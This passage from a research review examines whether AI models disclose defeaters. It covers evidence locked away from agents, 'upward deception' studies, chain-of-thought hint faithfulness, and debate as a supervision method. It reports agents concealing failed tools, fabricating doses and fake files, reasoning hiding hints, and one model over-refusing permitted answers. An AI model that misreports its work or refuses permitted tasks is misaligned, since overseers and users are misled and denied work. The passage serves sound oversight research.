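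The experiment made it easy to include everything, because the models had to summarise only six facts of about ten words each. A model that recommends an antibiotic from a chart with 200 entries has to choose which ones to mention, and nobody has picked out the entries that matter. The adverse facts were also not necessarily defeaters, since the researchers required only that each could plausibly affect the decision. Giannouris and colleagues therefore found only that models seldom drop a short adverse fact from a summary of a short list, even when their instructions give them a reason to.

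### Evidence the model cannot open

Organisations often let an AI agent (a model that works through a task using tools such as search) read only some of their files. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) contains 72 tasks built around this restriction. The tasks involve checking a business deal before it goes ahead, auditing compliance with rules, or responding to a security incident. In one task, the documents the model can read suggest that a deal should proceed with caution, but a restricted annex that it cannot open reveals an uninsured liability that ought to block the deal. One of the documents it can read notes that the review excludes restricted internal files.

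The model could not have mentioned the liability, but it could have mentioned the notice. The notice is itself an undercutting defeater, because it removes the reason to infer "there is no serious problem" from "these papers show no serious problem". The model cannot read the crucial document in 58 of the tasks but can in the other 14, so a model that always reported missing evidence would lose marks.

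Tallam's main measure is the share of incomplete tasks in which the answer looks complete but doesn't correctly report the gap. His preliminary results cover five models. On business deals, the rate was 29% for Claude Haiku (six of 21 tasks), 5% for GPT-4o (one task) and zero for Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B. All five scored zero on compliance audits. On security incidents, he tested only the three Claude models, which also scored zero.

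These rates are encouraging, but the samples are small. The 21 tasks are not independent, because each setting reuses six templates four times, and even if they were, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 13%. Tallam, who works for Kamiwaza AI, also ran the models through different software and cautions against reading the results as a ranking. Every task also signals that something is missing, so the results don't show how a model would behave if nothing in its papers hinted at the closed files.

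A warning also has to be specific to be of much use. A doctor who reads that the allergy records from another hospital are missing knows more about what to do next than one who reads that "some records were unavailable". Tallam scored each gap report from 0 to 1 by how well it identified the missing files, the unmet requirement and the conclusions affected. Opus averaged between 0.74 and 0.79 across the three settings. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.35 and 0.38 in the two settings where he tested it, although it never presented an incomplete answer as complete.

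Haiku was also sometimes too cautious. On security incidents, it refused to answer in 21% of the cases where the rules allowed a partial answer.

### Failures in the model's own work

Some defeaters arise only while an agent is working. If a user asks for a figure from a particular file and the file will not open, any figure the agent gives did not come from that file. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested whether agents report such failures. They gave 11 models 200 tasks in which a tool was broken or missing, or a file was useless or did not exist. They use the term "upward deception" for a final report that makes a task look more successful than it was, by analogy with employees who hide bad news from their managers. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

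| What went wrong | What counted as a failure to disclose | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | Answering without reporting it | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacked the information needed | Answering without reporting it | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file would not open, but one with a similar name did | Using the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
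| There was no download tool | Not reporting the failed download | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
| The file to be downloaded did not exist | Not reporting the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In one case, a user wanted the dose of the drug Xarelto from a document. The agent logged "Dose found: None" but gave a specific number in its answer. This defeater counts as withheld because it was in the agent's own log.

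Most of these figures mix omission with commission. An agent that invents a dose makes a false statement and also omits that the document gave no dose. Some agents also wrote a fake version of the file they had failed to download, in 22% of the tasks without a download tool and 45% of those with a nonexistent file. The task with two similar file names comes closest to pure omission, because the agent can copy its figures correctly from a real file and leave out only that it was the wrong one. On average, agents did this in just over half the cases. GPT-5, one of the models tested, also judged the answers. Its instructions were lenient about fabrication, so even a hint inside a fake file that the contents were synthetic counted as disclosure.

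Giannouris and colleagues found that models included 98.5% of adverse facts, while Guo and colleagues found that agents usually did not report their failures. The teams tested mostly different models, but that probably does not fully explain the difference. The 70B version of Llama 3.1 left out 2.3% of adverse facts when it had a goal to promote, and the larger 405B version failed to report a broken reading tool 35% of the time. The tasks probably matter more, because a drawback fits easily into a summary of six facts, but an agent asked for a dose has no obvious place to mention that a file would not open.

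The formula for silence from the previous section shows how much this difference matters to a reader. Suppose again that 20% of recommendations have a defeater, and that the writer finds all of them. If the writer reports 98.5% of them, a recommendation that mentions no defeater has a 0.4% chance of having one. If the writer reports only 37.5%, the average for the broken reading tool, the chance is 13.5%, so silence is much weaker reassurance.

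The results also confirm that a single model can report some kinds of problems more often than others. GPT-5 disclosed the problem every time the file did not exist, but when it had no download tool, it left the failed download unreported 72.5% of the time.

### Hints that change the answer

A justification can also leave out what led the model to its answer. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. To test whether this reasoning leaves out such influences, researchers add a hint to the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

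*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their explanations. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

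Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. He used 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from a broad test of academic subjects and 198 from a set of graduate-level science questions. For each question, the experiment went as follows:

1. The model answers the question without a hint.
2. The experimenter picks one of the three wrong options at random.
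3. The model answers the question again, this time with a hint pointing to that option.
4. If the model has switched to the hinted option, the experimenter counts the hint as having influenced it.
5. A judge then reads the reasoning from the second attempt to see whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

Five of the hints were pieces of text, and they changed answers 10,276 times. The sixth moved the hinted option to the top of the list, but it seldom worked, and Young left it out of the comparison. Using Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, he found that models acknowledged the text hints in 69.7% of the cases where they had an influence. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to the size of the model. It also depended on the hint:

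| What the hint claimed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

Young suggests that models may mention rule-breaking more readily because their training encourages them to flag it, whereas deferring to a professor or to their own earlier answer looks more innocent. This is a problem for people who rely on a model's advice, because they often reveal their own opinion and seldom supply a stolen answer key.

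The percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Young also used a second method, which searched for telltale words and sent unclear cases to three model judges. It put the overall rate at 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint at 97.3% instead of 53.9%. If the reasoning mentions the professor but presents the answer as the result of independent work, the word search counts that as acknowledgement, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 was checking for an admission that the answer depended on the hint. Different standards may also help explain why Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1, 74.8%, is higher than the 39% found in 2025. Young's hints were also more explicit, and the model may have changed in the meantime.

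Young searched for telltale words in the models' reasoning and final answers separately, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. He concludes that models recognise the influence of a hint and suppress it in the answer. That may be too strong, because a word search can't distinguish a passing mention from an admission, and some final answers may have been too short to explain anything, since the models were told to select exactly one option. The gap still matters because most readers see only the final answer, so they will usually not learn of the hint.

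### When an unmentioned hint is a defeater

Whether an unmentioned hint is a defeater depends on how the reader uses the answer. Suppose a doctor puts the odds that an antibiotic is suitable at 2 to 1. She tells a model she thinks it is suitable, and the model agrees. If she treats the agreement as an independent judgment with a likelihood ratio of 4, her odds rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. But if the model would have agreed with whatever she proposed, the likelihood ratio is 1, and her odds should stay at 2 to 1, or 67%. Her influence on the model's answer is therefore an undercutting defeater.

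The hint matters less if she relies on the model's stated reasons. Suppose the model cites the laboratory report and the kidney test, and she checks both. They support the antibiotic just as well whatever prompted the model to cite them. She should still worry that the model looked only for facts that supported her view and passed over the allergy. In that case, the allergy is the defeater, and the hint is a reason to look for a defeater.

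An unmentioned hint can even be a good reason for the answer. A real professor's opinion on her own subject is evidence, and a model that follows it without mentioning it omits support for its conclusion. In Young's experiment every hint pointed to an option marked as wrong, but a model has no general way of knowing that. His percentages therefore measure how often models disclose an influence, and not every undisclosed influence is an omitted defeater.

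### Whether silence proves the reasoning unfaithful

Researchers who run hint experiments usually call reasoning unfaithful if it does not mention a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that such reasoning may only be incomplete. A model's computation is spread across a large network, and any account of it in ordinary sentences has to leave things out. Reasoning could omit the hint and still accurately describe other steps that helped produce the answer.

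The researchers first repeated the usual experiment on three small models with three kinds of hint. When a hint influenced the answer, the reasoning did not acknowledge it in at least 80% of cases. They then ran further tests on those cases, including one that replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the original reasoning must have contributed to the original answer. By this test, more than 20% of the reasoning classed as unfaithful was faithful in many settings, and up to 60% in one.

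They also gave a model the question without the hint, together with the reasoning it had written when the hint was there. With the professor hint, this made the hinted answer more probable for all three small models, although the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The reasoning had therefore carried part of the hint's influence and was not just an explanation made up afterwards. In the larger model Qwen-3-32B, however, reasoning written when the hint was in the question's data made the hinted answer less probable.

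Zaman and Srivastava also generated many responses to each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses acknowledged it rose to nearly 90% for one model, gemma-3-4b, but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. They take the increase as a sign that the model could report the hint but often left it out for brevity.

However, a reader normally gets only one response. If each response had a 13% chance of acknowledging the hint, 16 independent responses would have an 89% chance of including at least one that did. A figure near 90% is therefore possible even if 87% of single responses don't acknowledge the hint. Zaman and Srivastava anticipate the objection that they are picking out favourable responses, and reply that extra responses made little difference for the other two hints in the small models. But extra responses would also make little difference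 if the models almost never mentioned those hints. If one response in 1,000 mentioned a hint, 16 responses would have only a 1.6% chance of including a mention.

Their judge was also unreliable. Only 36% of the reasoning it marked as acknowledging a hint did so, and it found only 31% of the reasoning that did. These errors roughly cancel in the totals. If the hand-checked sample was representative, the true number of acknowledgements was about 1.16 times the number the judge reported (0.36/0.31). The errors matter more when researchers select individual cases for further tests, so Zaman and Srivastava repeated the two tests that compare other measures of faithfulness, using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

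The objection shows that a justification isn't necessarily unfaithful because it omits an influence. But this is less reassuring to someone who has to act on the answer. If the doctor's opinion shaped the model's reasons, she needs to know that it did, whether the model used those reasons to reach its answer or made them up afterward, because they could mislead her just as badly in either case.

### Why models leave things out

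Guo and colleagues suggest that training favours answers that look helpful, coherent and complete, so when a tool fails, an agent produces something that looks like a finished task. They add that a short error message may be too weak a signal to prevent this. Young reports that in Anthropic's 2025 study, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model's successful outputs, sometimes taught models to exploit hints more often, but the models disclosed this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. So models can learn to exploit a hint without learning to disclose it. This does not establish that rewarding convincing text makes models less candid. To test that, researchers would need to train copies of one model with and without such a reward and compare what they leave out.

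Compression is another possible cause, because a short answer cannot mention everything. Many of the tasks set by Guo and colleagues required a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When the researchers removed that requirement for three models, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi-K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. Developers often require fixed formats to make a system more dependable, so formats with no place to report problems may be a common cause of omissions. But lack of space cannot account for all of them, since about half or more of each model's failures still went unreported without the fixed format.

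A model may also omit a fact because it never retrieved it. The experiments with locked documents and broken tools include such failures, but in each of them the model had a sign that its search was incomplete, and not reporting this was a separate fault. Giannouris and colleagues ruled out failed retrieval by supplying every fact in the prompt. These experiments therefore measure how often models report the information they have, which is the reporting rate *r* in the formula for silence. They provide little evidence about defeaters that a model could have found but never looked for, and so almost none about the finding rate *f*.

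### Asking the model to disclose

Asking a model to disclose defeaters can reduce omissions without eliminating them. Guo and colleagues added instructions to their file-reading tasks that told agents not to guess and to report anything unusual. The share of undisclosed failures fell from 64% to 25% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 83% to 50% for Kimi-K2 and from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5. The agents could therefore have disclosed many of the failures they originally left out.

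Giannouris and colleagues tried a similar instruction on two small models. They told each model to cover all the facts without softening or exaggerating any, but left its promotional goal in place. The goal's effect on wording fell by nearly two thirds in both models. The imbalance it had introduced between favourable and adverse facts almost vanished in Llama 3.1 8B but fell by less than a third in Qwen3-8B.

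Developers can also train models to disclose. Guo and colleagues think that OpenAI's training of GPT-5 against deception probably explains why it always admitted that a nonexistent file was missing. If they are right, the training had limited effect in other situations, because the same model did not mention a broken reading tool 62.5% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava raise a similar doubt about verbalization finetuning, which trains models to admit when they exploit a flaw in how they earn rewards. Its tests closely resemble its training examples, so it is unclear whether models would also disclose in other situations. They also worry that developers will train models to mention the artificial hints that researchers use, which would improve scores without making models more likely to disclose the influences that matter in real use.

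## Experiments on whether people notice what is missing

A model's omission does less harm if readers make up for it. A reader might notice the particular fact that is missing, as a doctor does when she asks about allergies, or might trust a one-sided text less without knowing what it lacks. Psychologists and economists have mostly tested the second ability, in experiments that did not involve AI. Newer experiments test how well people judge model-written answers and drafts.

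### Branches cut from a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that lists the ways a system can fail, grouped into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people allow for branches removed from the tree. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment again.

Three groups of college students saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start. One group saw the full tree, with six named branches and a seventh called "All Other Problems". The other two groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. All three groups read instructions saying that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility. Everyone then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

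Students who fully accounted for the missing branches would have moved the failures from those branches into "All Other Problems". The table shows the result for the group whose tree lacked the starting system, ignition and mischief branches. The last column is approximate because it relies on Slovic and colleagues' remark that the "other" category only doubled.

| Failures per 100 | Full tree | Pruned tree, with full allowance | Pruned tree, as students judged it |
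|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, fuel and other engine problems | 53 | 53 | about 84 |
| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39 | not shown | not shown |
| All other problems | 8 | 47 | about 16 |

The students moved only about 8 of the 39 missing failures into the "other" category and spread the rest over the branches they could see. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start. The second result is more worrying for anyone who reads justifications, because it suggests that a shorter list of dangers makes the whole danger look smaller. The students' estimates also suggest that a line such as "other factors may apply" does little good, since the students had such a line in front of them, with a blank for their estimate.

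The experiment compared the two groups' guesses with each other, not with repair records. Students who saw the full tree may have overestimated mischief just because it was listed. So the result shows that people's estimates depend on what is on the list, but not which list gave the better estimates.

One explanation is that people judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and a missing branch does not prompt them to think of its causes. Another is that the students assumed an expert had drawn the tree and reasonably inferred that anything left out was unimportant. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate these explanations, along with a third, that the categories are ambiguous. They varied how credible the tree's cover story was and, separately, observed which causes people came up with. Their results pointed to what came to mind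 rather than trust in the tree. If the same holds for justifications, telling readers to trust a model less will not be enough, because a suspicious reader still has to think of the allergy.

### One-sided evidence and silence

Most justifications are arguments rather than lists like fault trees. In *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave people the background to legal disputes and asked them to predict how jurors would decide. Some participants also read the arguments of one side's lawyer, and others read the arguments of both. Those who read one side knew that they had, and could have worked out the other side's case from the background. Their predictions still favoured the side they had read, and they were more confident but less accurate than the people who had read both. Asking them to assess the strength of the other side reduced the bias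 but did not remove it.

With the lawyers' arguments, there was no correct answer for how much the missing side should have counted. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, used numbers, so there was one. Participants estimated an unknown quantity from a set of signals, but they saw a further signal only if it resembled the first one they had received. Suppose the four signals are 70, 80, 120 and 130, and a participant sees only the two above 100. Their average is 125, while the average of all four is 100. Somebody who knows the rule can infer that the hidden signals were low and reduce the estimate. A substantial share of participants just averaged what they saw. Further treatments suggested that for many of them the hidden signals never came to mind, and the mistake was more common when the problem took more computation.

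*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) gives the sender a motive for withholding information, which participants in Enke's experiment did not have to consider. It is a laboratory version of the disclosure games described earlier. A sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and can either show it to a receiver or stay silent, but cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns more if the guess is high, and the receiver earns more if it is accurate. In theory, receivers should end up treating silence as a 1.

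In practice, senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones, and receivers who saw no number guessed too high. The senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average, so they were right to think they would gain by withholding low numbers. Receivers became sceptical enough only after repeated feedback. They at least knew that the sender had a number, whereas a doctor reading a model's recommendation does not know whether there is anything to disclose.

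### Five ways to present a model's answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether models' explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers recruited high school graduates online and gave them problems that they could follow but mostly could not solve. The problems covered mathematics, physics and chemistry and came from the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology.

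Each participant saw eight problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everybody, and the software drew the other four at random from a larger set. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment, on top of a fixed $3. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which differed in what came with the answer:

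- nothing;
- the reasoning trace, which is the model's full chain of thought;
- a summary of that trace, by another model;
- a case for the answer, by a model with instructions to explain why it was correct;
- a case for and against the answer, by a model with instructions to give reasons why it might be correct and reasons why it might not.

The main measure is "false trust", the share of a group's accepted answers that were wrong. The group that saw both cases accepted 65 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so its false trust was 45/110, or 40.9%.

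| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 45.8% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 46.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 49.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Case for | 74.0% | 42.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Case for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

(The accuracy figures come from the paper's appendix. They agree with the other columns, while those in the main text differ slightly for some groups.)

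Even the best groups were only about 60% accurate, when random guessing would give 50%. Only the group that saw both cases rejected more than half of the wrong answers. People who saw just the case for the answer rejected 42% of the wrong ones, fewer than people who saw no explanation.

Participants were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. The researchers asked whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes most often for the case for the answer (83% of responses), although a different model had written it afterwards without access to DeepSeek R1's reasoning. They said yes least often for the reasoning trace (56.5%). When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgments were right. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 36% of the time,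 and 67% of their judgments were right. A confusing trace may have been a useful warning, since most of the answers that came with unhelpful traces were wrong.

### Whether only two-sided explanations help

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that presenting both cases is "the only condition that genuinely improves" people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A group that could not tell them apart would accept right and wrong answers equally often. With no explanation, participants accepted right answers 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The difference was 21 points with either both cases or the reasoning trace, 16 points with the case for the answer, and 15 points with the summary.

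They also write that only the two-sided group accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the group with no explanation, but the summary group did both too, by 6 and 3 points. The trace group also did both, though its gain in rejecting wrong answers was a negligible 0.2 points. False trust was lower with every kind of explanation than with none.

People accepted answers more often with the trace than with the two-sided explanation. The trace group accepted 64.5% of all answers and the two-sided group 57.3%, the same share as the group with no explanation. Which explanation is better depends on how often the model is wrong and how harmful each kind of mistake is. If 20 of every 100 recommendations were wrong and readers behaved as they did in the experiment, the two-sided explanation would lead them to accept about 1.4 fewer wrong recommendations than the trace would, but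 to reject about 5.8 more right ones. The two-sided explanation would then be better if accepting a wrong recommendation did more than about four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is probably true for an antibiotic that could kill the patient, where rejecting the recommendation may only mean checking the chart again.

Even the difference between those two groups is uncertain. The appendix compares the two-sided explanation with each alternative, using a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between problems. For each comparison it gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the two presentations had the same effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

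| Two-sided explanation compared with | Accuracy | Accepting wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | p = 0.032 | p = 0.156 |
| Reasoning trace | p = 0.933 | p = 0.139 |
| Summary of the trace | p = 0.420 | p = 0.474 |
| Case for | p = 0.464 | p = 0.017 |

Two of these eight comparisons are significant, and none of the four on accepting right answers is. Neither of the two would stay significant under a strict correction for all 12 comparisons, which requires a p-value below about 0.004. For both, the simpler intervals in the same appendix, which leave out those differences between people and problems, are also consistent with no difference.

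The sample is too small to show that two-sided explanations are better than reasoning traces. The percentages for the two-sided group fit 96 judgments of wrong answers, or 24 people, and those for the trace group fit 100, so one person's data may be missing. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 7 points would require roughly 770 such judgments, or about 190 people, in each group. The figures lend some support to the claim that people accept more wrong answers when they see only a case for an answer than when they see a case for and against it.

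### How far the result carries over to omitted defeaters

A case for an answer resembles a justification that omits its defeaters, while a case for and against resembles one that includes them. The comparison is imperfect, partly because many of these problems have deductive solutions, which omitted facts cannot weaken. An explanation that argues for a wrong answer to such a problem must therefore contain a false step or leave out a necessary one. So participants who were persuaded had often missed an error of commission.

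The model that wrote the case against also did not know whether the answer was wrong. In one example from the paper, DeepSeek R1 had evaluated an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed possible slips, such as forgetting to halve a result, without identifying an actual one. In the hospital example, the equivalent would be a note that laboratories sometimes mix up samples, which is a much weaker reason for doubt than the fact that this sample tube had the wrong label. If generic doubts helped participants reject wrong answers, a real defeater might help more, but this experiment did not deliberately include any.

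Length may also have affected the results. The two-sided explanation could be up to 500 words long, while the case for the answer was limited to 250, so the two-sided group may have spent longer on each problem. Another group given 500 words of argument for the answer would have shown whether length mattered.

### Physicians and planted errors

The closest test of whether people notice omissions comes from medicine. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and had physicians review the drafts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors, meaning plainly wrong statements.

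This result is surprising after the fault-tree experiments, where people hardly allowed for what was missing. But a physician reviewing a reply can compare it with the patient's message, and she knows roughly what a reply should contain from having written many herself, whereas the students had nothing to compare their tree with.

Equal detection rates may also both be low. A physician who skims the drafts would miss omissions and false statements alike. The rates also depend on which errors researchers plant. If the omission is glaring and the false statement is subtle, reviewers may catch both equally often, even if omissions are generally harder to notice.

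Fox and colleagues found that model judges detect omissions in clinical notes much less well than additions and alterations. They take a study of physicians to suggest that this weakness is specific to machines and not inherent in reviewing. The hypothesis is reasonable, but its only evidence from people is that one study, which used different texts and different errors. A proper test would give physicians and models the same notes.

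### What makes a gap noticeable

Expertise helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. Fischhoff and his colleagues repeated their experiment with professional car mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience. According to Slovic and colleagues, the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. The result was more encouraging in a similar task reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, where people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, though they still did not allow fully for what was missing.

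The participants in the explanation experiment also rated how well they knew each problem. With no explanation, those who said they knew the answer at once judged 80% of the model's answers correctly. Those who thought they might solve the problem with more time and those who could not solve it each judged 47% correctly. Those who claimed to know had written down their own answer first, so they could compare it with the model's. Yet this group's accuracy was lowest, at 61.5%, when they saw both cases. Perhaps the arguments against a right answer persuaded some of them to reject it, but Palod and colleagues do not report how many judgments these percentages rest on, and some of the subgroups must be very small.

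Expertise of this kind covers general facts. It doesn't include facts about a particular car or patient, but an expert has an advantage because she may think to look for them.

A list can help people consider causes they would otherwise miss, but they may then give those causes too much weight. Students who saw the full fault tree, which named the starting system, the ignition and mischief, attributed 39 of every 100 failures to them. Students who did not see those categories named barely allowed for them.

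An alternative view can also expose a gap. Palod and colleagues cite research by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw answers in isolation found those with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with genuine ones. They also cite a study by Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. Unlike an omission, an inconsistency is visible on the page. A source can help with omissions because a reader can open it and may find what the explanation left out.

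Feedback worked in the disclosure game, where receivers had many chances to learn what silence meant. Doctors seldom get such clear feedback. If a model omits an allergy and the patient reacts badly to an antibiotic, the doctor will probably go back to the chart and find it. But if the model omits that a cheaper or safer drug would have worked as well, the patient recovers and nobody has a reason to look for the omission.

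## Experiments that give the reader an opposing argument

An opposing model that is rewarded for defeating the antibiotic recommendation has an incentive to look for omitted facts and tell the doctor about them, such as the allergy or the safer drug that would have worked as well.

An opposing argument exposes an omission only if the opponent knows the omitted fact, gains by stating it, and makes the doctor see how much it matters. If the opponent knows the fact 90% of the time, states it in 90% of those cases, and convinces the doctor in 90% of the cases where it does, it exposes only about 73% of omissions (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Milgrom and Roberts's result about competing parties mainly concerns whether somebody gains by stating the fact. Experiments have to test whether the opponent knows the fact and whether the doctor sees how much it matters.

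The rules of the exchange also have to let the opponent bring up something the text doesn't mention. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe this problem in debates they organised between people. Their rules made each debater pick one of the other side's claims to dispute. A dishonest debater could therefore make claims that were each correct but misleading together, which left the opponent no false claim to dispute. The antibiotic recommendation would have been hard to dispute under those rules, since all three of its reasons are true. Barnes and Christiano solved this by adding a question to every round, asking which answer is better given the claims made in that round. An opponent can dispute the answer to that question by bringing up the allergy.

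### Consultancy and debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which the judge hears from one expert who may be arguing for the wrong answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested both with people in all the roles. The judge chose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story that only the experts could read. Most of the 19 participants were undergraduates from New York University's debate team.

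A debate went as follows:

1. The judge reads the question and both answers, and states how probable each answer is.
2. Each debater writes an opening statement for one answer without seeing the other's statement. It can be up to 750 characters long and can include up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marks as genuine.
3. The judge reads both statements, asks questions or comments, and revises the probabilities.
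4. The judge either ends the debate or accepts a small penalty for another round, in which the debaters reply in turn.

In consultancy, the judge questions a single expert, the consultant, who gets twice as much space as a debater. The consultant is assigned at random to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference is just significant (p = 0.04), but the split between the two groups wasn't cleanly random, because the researchers added consultancy partway through the project. Consultants revealed more of the story on average (5.8%) than the two debaters did together (3.5%), but consultants arguing for the wrong answer chose what to reveal.

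The researchers then went through the sessions in which the judge had chosen wrongly. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies (apparently 13 of 25), the judge failed to get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 46% of the mistaken debates (apparently 11 of 24), the debater defending the right answer failed to present important evidence. In another five mistaken consultancies, the consultant had the right answer but left out important evidence for it. So missing evidence played a part in mistakes in 18 of 96 consultancies (19%) and 11 of 154 debates (7%). Evidence may have been missing more often, since nobody examined the sessions in which the judge chose correctly.

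Debate also changed why evidence was omitted. A consultant defending the wrong answer gains by withholding the evidence against it, but a debater defending the right answer gains by presenting that evidence, so debaters who left it out had presumably overlooked it or misjudged its importance. Debate removed many withheld defeaters, and most of the omissions that remained were missed defeaters. Presenting the evidence wasn't always enough. In 38% of the debates they got wrong, judges did not take in a clear argument from the debater who was right, and in 25% they stopped after one round, before either side could reply.

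In 2023, Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the expert and found no advantage for debate. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted little useful evidence and was bad at defending wrong answers, so an opponent had less deception to expose. Later experiments with stronger models have given different results.

### Debates between newer models

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue about 121 factual claims concerning COVID-19, such as the claim that cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. They judged a claim true or false, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy, and then judged it again. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

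Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The small change in consultancy hides two large ones, which appear when one combines the researchers' more detailed figures according to which side the consultant took:

| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, all sessions | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Consultant argued for the right verdict | 61.9% | 83.9% |
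| Consultant argued for the wrong verdict | 60.9% | 37.4% |

Judges moved a long way towards whatever the consultant argued. They could ask questions, but had little success in working out which one-sided arguments to resist. The benefit of debate was clearest for judges with mainstream views, who went from a right verdict to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptical judges were also more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but only by 4.7 points, which could be chance.

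*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar topics. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market in supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. The experiment involved 507 people in five conditions. Each person chose between two statements, read a single debate or took part in a consultancy, and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) but barely changed with consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

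The gain from debate is probably smaller than it looks. The percentages imply a debate group of about 92 people, whose initial accuracy happened to be well below 50%. If they had all picked their second answer at random, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%, and that rise would be half of the gain. Random guessing would also produce a final score as good as theirs about 9% of the time.

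Two other groups in the experiment make the result more convincing. Both read a debate and then discussed it, one with other people and the other with two models. Reading the debate raised accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0% in the first group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the second. Neither change is significant alone, but across all three groups combined, about 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, which is hard to attribute to guessing. The discussions that followed made almost no difference.

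### What final accuracy leaves out

Rahman and Carro and their colleagues measured whether judges reached the right answer, but did not report how often a debater named a fact that the other side had omitted. Accuracy can improve for other reasons. A debater may catch the other side in a false statement, or offer good reasons for the right answer without mentioning anything the other side omitted. A reader who faces two confident, contradictory arguments may also become more careful.

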